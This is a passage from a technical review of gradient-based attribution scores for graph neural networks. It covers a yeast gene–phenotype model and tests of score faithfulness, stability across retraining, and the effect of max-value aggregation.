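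The researcher has to remove the whole fact, including both edges of a phenotype that involves a chemical. If the researcher removes only one edge, the network can still get the information from the other, and a real interaction may look like zero.

The same four predictions can be used to check whether the effects multiply. In the earlier example, predicted growth is 0.72 with both facts, 0.9 or 0.8 with only one, and 1 with neither. The four-way difference is 0.02, but the four-way difference of the logarithms is zero because 0.72 × 1 = 0.9 × 0.8. A biologist who expects effects to multiply should use the logarithms.

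A negative result can mean either that two inputs are redundant or that they work against each other. Kim and colleagues separate these cases with a redundancy score, which is high when one input alone raises the output about as much as both together. At a = b = 1, the score is 1 for a + b - ab and 0 for -2ab. It counts only increases in the output, so someone studying facts that lower growth would first have to reverse the sign of the prediction.

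To find out whether the product itself helped, the researcher should compare the top pairs with pairs made by swapping their partners. If the list pairs inositol with salt and glutamate with bleomycin, the swapped pairs would include inositol with bleomycin and glutamate with salt. These contain the same traits, so their single scores are similarly large. If their interactions are just as strong as those of the top pairs, the products identified influential traits but not which ones interact most strongly with each other. In either case, the researcher should choose an experiment using the measured interactions rather than the products.

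## Whether the scores hold up on graph models

Most tests of input-times-gradient used images. The few on graph models are more encouraging. The scores changed when the weights did, and removing high-scoring inputs usually changed the prediction more than removing others. But networks trained from different random starts often differ in which inputs matter most. The yeast network also takes the largest neighbour value in each coordinate, which can make the scores badly wrong.

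### Taking the largest neighbour value

Suppose a gene has two neighbours with values of 0.90 and 0.89 in one coordinate, and the network outputs the larger. A small change to the second neighbour doesn't affect the output, so its gradient and score are both 0. The first neighbour gets a score of 0.90. But silencing it lowers the output by only 0.01, because the network then outputs the second neighbour's 0.89. The first neighbour's score is therefore 90 times too large.

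Averaging doesn't have this problem, and neither does adding up:

| How the network combines neighbours | Score of first | Effect of silencing first | Score of second | Effect of silencing second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest value | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| Sum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With a sum, unlike an average, deleting an edge has the same effect as silencing its message.

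Taking the largest value also makes the scores fragile. If retraining raises the second neighbour's value to 0.91, the two neighbours' scores switch from 0.90 and 0 to 0 and 0.91, although the output has hardly changed.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero still gives the first neighbour all the credit, because it scales both values down together and the first stays larger along the whole path. Shapley values would give the two neighbours 0.455 and 0.445. Their product score is 0, while their four-way difference is 0.90 - 0.90 - 0.89 + 0 = -0.89, because they are almost completely redundant.

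The damage is smaller when there are many coordinates. If 30 neighbours are equally likely to have the largest value in each of 128 coordinates, each will have it in about four, and the chance that a given neighbour has it in none is about 1%. A fact will therefore rarely disappear from the list by accident, but its score will depend on a few coordinates and may be far too high in each. This is easy to check when the values are positive, because silencing the largest value lowers that coordinate by exactly the gap between the largest and second-largest.

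### Shared neighbours and longer paths

A fact shared by both genes contributes to the prediction twice, and its node score combines the two contributions. Suppose the fact has the value 1, the genes' embeddings are 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, and the prediction is their product, 6. The fact's node score is 5, while its edge to the first gene scores 3 and its edge to the second scores 2. A ranking based on node scores would put the fact on both genes' lists with a score of 5 and multiply the two scores to get 25. Edge scores separate the contributions through each gene, and their product is 3 × 2 = 6, but the four-way difference for the two edges is only 6 - 4 - 3 + 2 = 1.

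Edge scores have a different problem in networks with more than one round of message passing. In the earlier four-node graph, node C scores 4 for A's final value, but the edge from C to A scores 5.75. The edge carries 2 in the first round, which is half of C's starting value, and 3.75 in the second, which is half of C's updated value. That updated value includes contributions from C's neighbours, so 1.5 of the edge's total comes from D and 0.25 from A itself.

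In the yeast graph, the edge from "inositol use" to a gene can likewise carry information the inositol node has received from its neighbours, such as broader categories. If messages also pass from genes to phenotypes, the edge will carry information about other genes that affect inositol use. A high edge score is therefore evidence that some information passing through the inositol node matters, but that information may not be about inositol use itself.

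Some of this blurring may be visible in cancer data. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify breast tissue samples from gene activity on a graph of related proteins. They averaged the integrated gradients scores of genes at each distance from BRCA1, a well-known breast cancer gene. BRCA1 scored 0, its immediate neighbours averaged 0.047, and genes two steps away averaged 0.022. Three other cancer genes showed the same pattern, so ranking genes by their own scores would miss all four.

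The zeros may come partly from the genes' input values, not only from the graph. Integrated gradients multiplies by the input. The plain gradient, which doesn't, gave two of these genes, ESR1 and TP53, scores of about 0.04.

### Swapping atoms in an alloy

In *Validating Graph Neural Network Feature Attribution Through Local Perturbations*, Tenorio and Chapman (2026) tested whether scores change in the right place when the input changes. Their network, whose nodes are atoms, predicts how strongly an alloy of cobalt, molybdenum, iron, nickel and copper tends to separate into simpler alloys. The last layer gives every feature a positive score, and the scores add up to the prediction, so they are parts of the output rather than gradients.

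Tenorio and Chapman swapped a high-scoring cobalt atom with a low-scoring atom of iron or molybdenum. The scores changed most at the swapped sites, and the changes faded to almost nothing within two or three layers of surrounding atoms. The prediction changed much less. In the cobalt-rich alloy, it fell from 0.208 to 0.186 electronvolts per atom.

This is good evidence that the scores are local but weak evidence that they are faithful. A network with random weights also passes messages only between nearby atoms, so its scores would probably fade with distance too. The test did not include a random network for comparison.

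The study's ranking of elements also shares a problem with the yeast list, because it adds up the scores of all the atoms of each element. Even if every atom scored the same, cobalt's share of the total score would rise from 15% to 55% as its share of the atoms did.

### Randomizing a weather model

Randomization tests on graph models are rare. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful one in *GNN-VIEW*, on a graph network that forecasts global weather six hours ahead. They randomized all the weights in copies of the network, using five different seeds, and compared the copies' scores with the original's on 50 randomly chosen predictions and 50 of the original network's worst.

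The random networks' scores resembled one another more than they resembled the trained network's, so training had changed the scores. Integrated gradients and input-times-gradient both passed this test and were similarly sensitive to the weights.

The choice of correlation matters here, as it did for images. A forecast for one place depends mostly on nearby inputs, so nearly all scores are close to zero in every network. Lucatelli and colleagues used ordinary correlation because these near-zero scores would have inflated a rank correlation.

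For integrated gradients, a map of the scores looked almost nothing like a map of the inputs, but weather variables with larger values still tended to get a larger share of the total score. Input values are therefore more likely to distort a ranked list of variables than a map.

The test used only one trained network, so it doesn't show how closely two trained networks would agree. Some of the difference between the trained and random scores could be specific to that training run.

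### Removing what scores highly

Fidelity measures test a ranking by changing the inputs and recording how much the prediction changes. If the ranking is right, removing the top inputs should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only those inputs should change it little.

Attribution scores for the weather model also did well on this kind of test. The model takes 166 fields as input, each holding one variable at one time for the whole globe. Lucatelli and colleagues replaced each field with its average and measured how much the forecast changed. Both attribution methods predicted these changes better than the size of the field's values did. In their deletion tests, they never removed the most recent value of the variable being forecast at the target location. The network copies that value straight to the output, so any method that ranked it first would have looked good.

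In the largest comparison, *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) used eight methods to generate about two million explanations of two-layer graph convolutional networks (GCNs) and graph attention networks (GATs). A GCN takes a weighted average of neighbours with weights fixed by the graph, while a GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

Their main measure, pertinence, is the share of steps at which removing inputs in order of score has reduced the output more than removing them in random order. Random scores should get about 0.5, or somewhat less because ties count as failures.

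| Prediction | Input-times-gradient, features | Saliency, features | Input-times-gradient, edges | Saliency, edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class of a node | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Number for a node | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Class of an edge | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Number for an edge | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

Saliency here is the gradient without multiplying by the input. Integrated gradients stayed within 0.01 of input-times-gradient throughout but took up to about 100 times as long, so Nerini and colleagues recommend input-times-gradient as the default for graphs. The last row is closest to the yeast task, which also predicts a number for a pair of nodes. However, the researchers warn that their edge results for numerical predictions may depend on their synthetic data.

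The gap between the two methods on edges probably arises because saliency usually discards the gradient's sign. If it kept the sign, the two scores would be equal when every edge has an input of 1. Removing edges by the size of the gradient removes some that were lowering the output, which raises it. Keeping the sign seems to matter a great deal on graphs.

*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) reports a larger difference between input-times-gradient and integrated gradients. The method averages each feature's absolute score over ten varied nodes from each class and keeps the top 20 features. Of the two fidelity measures reported, Fid⁻ is the accuracy the network retains when given only those 20 features, and Fid⁺ is the accuracy it loses when given only the others.

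The table shows Fid⁻ for two networks of scientific papers, Cora and CiteSeer, and one of university web pages, Wisconsin. The features are words. In each round, GIN (graph isomorphism network) adds up the neighbours and passes the sum through a small neural network. IG stands for integrated gradients and IxG for input-times-gradient.

| Network | Cora, IG | Cora, IxG | CiteSeer, IG | CiteSeer, IxG | Wisconsin, IG | Wisconsin, IxG |
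| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 0.775 | 0.756 | 0.627 | 0.533 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| GAT | 0.634 | 0.548 | 0.794 | 0.364 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.884 | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.468 | 0.578 | 0.436 |
| GIN | 0.718 | 0.405 | 0.401 | 0.237 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Input-times-gradient never did better than the other method. It came close on Cora with a GCN but did much worse with GIN. The ties at 0.200 on Wisconsin are no better than guessing among its five classes. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

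The two studies may disagree because their tests make changes of different sizes. Keeping only 20 of Cora's 1,433 words moves a paper almost all the way to the zero baseline. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along that path, while input-times-gradient uses only the gradient at the original paper. Nerini and colleagues remove or replace inputs one at a time and stop once the prediction has changed enough or after 100 changes.

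High fidelity also doesn't prove that a score describes the network. Sahoo and Mishra tried choosing the most common words in each class, which requires no network. On Cora this scored 0.773, against 0.793 for integrated gradients and 0.153 for random words. On a co-authorship graph, the common words beat integrated gradients, 0.924 to 0.903.

Perez Zambrano (2025), in *Explainable GNNs in Biomedicine*, compared input-times-gradient with other explanation methods on a gene–disease graph and a set of protein graphs, using several measures of quality. No method was best on every measure.

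### Planted answers

Another way to test an attribution is to build data where the right answer is known. Sanchez-Lengeling and co-workers did this for graph attributions in 2020, using tasks where a program can compute which nodes determine the label. GraphXAI, which Agarwal and co-workers published in 2023, generates synthetic graphs with known explanations.

Faber and co-workers warned in 2021 that the planted answer may not be what the network uses. Suppose a graph is positive whenever it contains a ring of five nodes, and all positive graphs, but no others, also contain a node with three neighbours. A network could classify every graph correctly by detecting that node alone. A faithful attribution would highlight only that node and score poorly for missing the other four. Nerini and colleagues avoid planted answers for this reason.

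The warning applies to the synthetic tests by Higgins and colleagues. They raised the activity of a connected group of genes and measured how much of the total attribution fell on that group. Integrated gradients assigned 72% to the group, and the plain gradient assigned 46%. The network's predictions were always correct, but it might have needed only a few of the group's genes to make them, in which case 46% could be the more faithful result.

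Sahoo and Mishra instead planted a single yes-or-no feature, present in 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the others, and trained new networks with it. Integrated gradients ranked the feature in the top three for all 11 combinations of dataset and network, and first for nine. This is a reasonable test of whether a score can expose a shortcut, though counting common features would probably have found the planted one too.

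The simulations by Anakok and colleagues are the most relevant to interactions, because in some of them a feature's effect depends on the node's group. The team simulated 30 networks of each type and measured the AUC, which here is the chance that a feature with a real effect gets a larger absolute score than a noise feature.

With six real features, 50 noise features and no groups, input-times-gradient had an AUC of 0.976. It got the sign right for every feature that increased the number of links, but for only 1% of those that decreased it. The gradient alone got every sign right, but its AUC was lower, at 0.879.

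The sign errors arose because Anakok and colleagues averaged the scores over nodes, and the feature values were centred on zero. If the gradient is always -1 and two nodes have values of 2 and -2, their scores are -2 and 2. These average to 0, so the average doesn't show that the feature lowers the output. Edge scores with an input of 1 don't have this problem.

When a feature had opposite effects in two groups, the AUC fell to 0.608. In a more realistic simulation of people recording insects on plants, the AUC was 0.942 with two groups but only 0.556 with 83, barely better than guessing. The low AUCs may be only partly due to the scores. In the two-group simulations, the network didn't get the group labels as input. With 83 groups it did, but 1,000 observers make only about 12 per group, which may be too few to learn from.

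### Training again from another random start

If two equally accurate networks produce different lists, a biologist has no reason to prefer one list to the other. Many studies can't detect this problem. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that earlier work trained one graph network with a fixed seed and varied only the seed of the explanation method. It trains ten networks instead, because a network's robustness varies a lot with its starting weights. Nerini and colleagues give input-times-gradient a perfect 1.00 for "stability", which means only that running the method twice on the same network gives the same scores.

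Sahoo and Mishra retrained each network with five seeds, which also changed the split between training and test data. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features that two top-20 lists share by the number that appear in either. These results are for integrated gradients:

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | GIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 0.902 | 0.291 | 0.334 | 0.206 |
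| CiteSeer | 0.292 | 0.111 | 0.187 | 0.167 |
| Wisconsin | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.496 | 0.125 |
| Squirrel (Wikipedia pages) | 0.038 | 0.199 | 0.239 | 1.000 |

An overlap of 0.902 means two lists share about 19 of their 20 features, and 0.334 means they share 10. The average over all 13 datasets and four kinds of network was about 0.27, or roughly 8 shared features.

The perfect agreement between seeds on Squirrel is misleading. With only those 20 features, the network's accuracy was 0.200, no better than guessing among five classes, so the shared features were of no use to the networks. Agreement between seeds is worth checking, but it doesn't show that a list is right.

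*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reports similar instability in models that plan delivery routes. It compares gradient attributions from four separately trained versions of each model. Two versions agreed on the most important node only about half the time, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did no better. Many nodes had similar scores, so small differences between versions changed their order.

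Multiplying scores makes the disagreement between networks worse. Suppose two networks share 10 of the top 20 facts for each of two genes. Pairing each fact for one gene with each fact for the other gives 400 pairs per network. The networks share only 100 of these pairs, so the overlap falls from one half to one quarter.

Anakok and colleagues handled this sensibly in their study of real plants and pollinators by training the network 30 times, ranking 1,826 scores each time and reporting the median rank. The yeast researchers could do the same with their ten trained versions.

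### Which networks suit the scores

On graphs, the finding that the input dominates the scores applies to node features but not to edge scores. The weather model's variable rankings showed some signs of this dominance. For word features, which are 0 or 1, the main risk is that shared zeros make two networks look alike in a randomization test.

Ancona and colleagues got poor results on a large image network, but those results are less relevant here because many graph networks are closer in depth to the shallow text classifier on which the scores did well. Nerini and colleagues tested networks with two layers, which may explain why input-times-gradient did so well there.

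The scores work best on a shallow network that averages or adds up the features of each node's neighbours and has few nonlinear steps. GCNs come close to this, and on Cora they had the smallest gap between the two attribution methods and the most stable lists. The extra nonlinear layers in GIN probably explain its larger gap. Attention adds a different complication, because removing one neighbour gives more weight to the others.

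The yeast network has only two rounds of message passing, but it takes the largest neighbour value, multiplies two embeddings and adds a nonlinear layer. None of these studies compares the same network with average and largest-value aggregation, so we don't know how much taking the largest value harms the scores in practice. Retraining the yeast network with averages would test this directly. If the retrained network predicted growth equally well, its scores would be better to use, and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the original came from taking the largest value.
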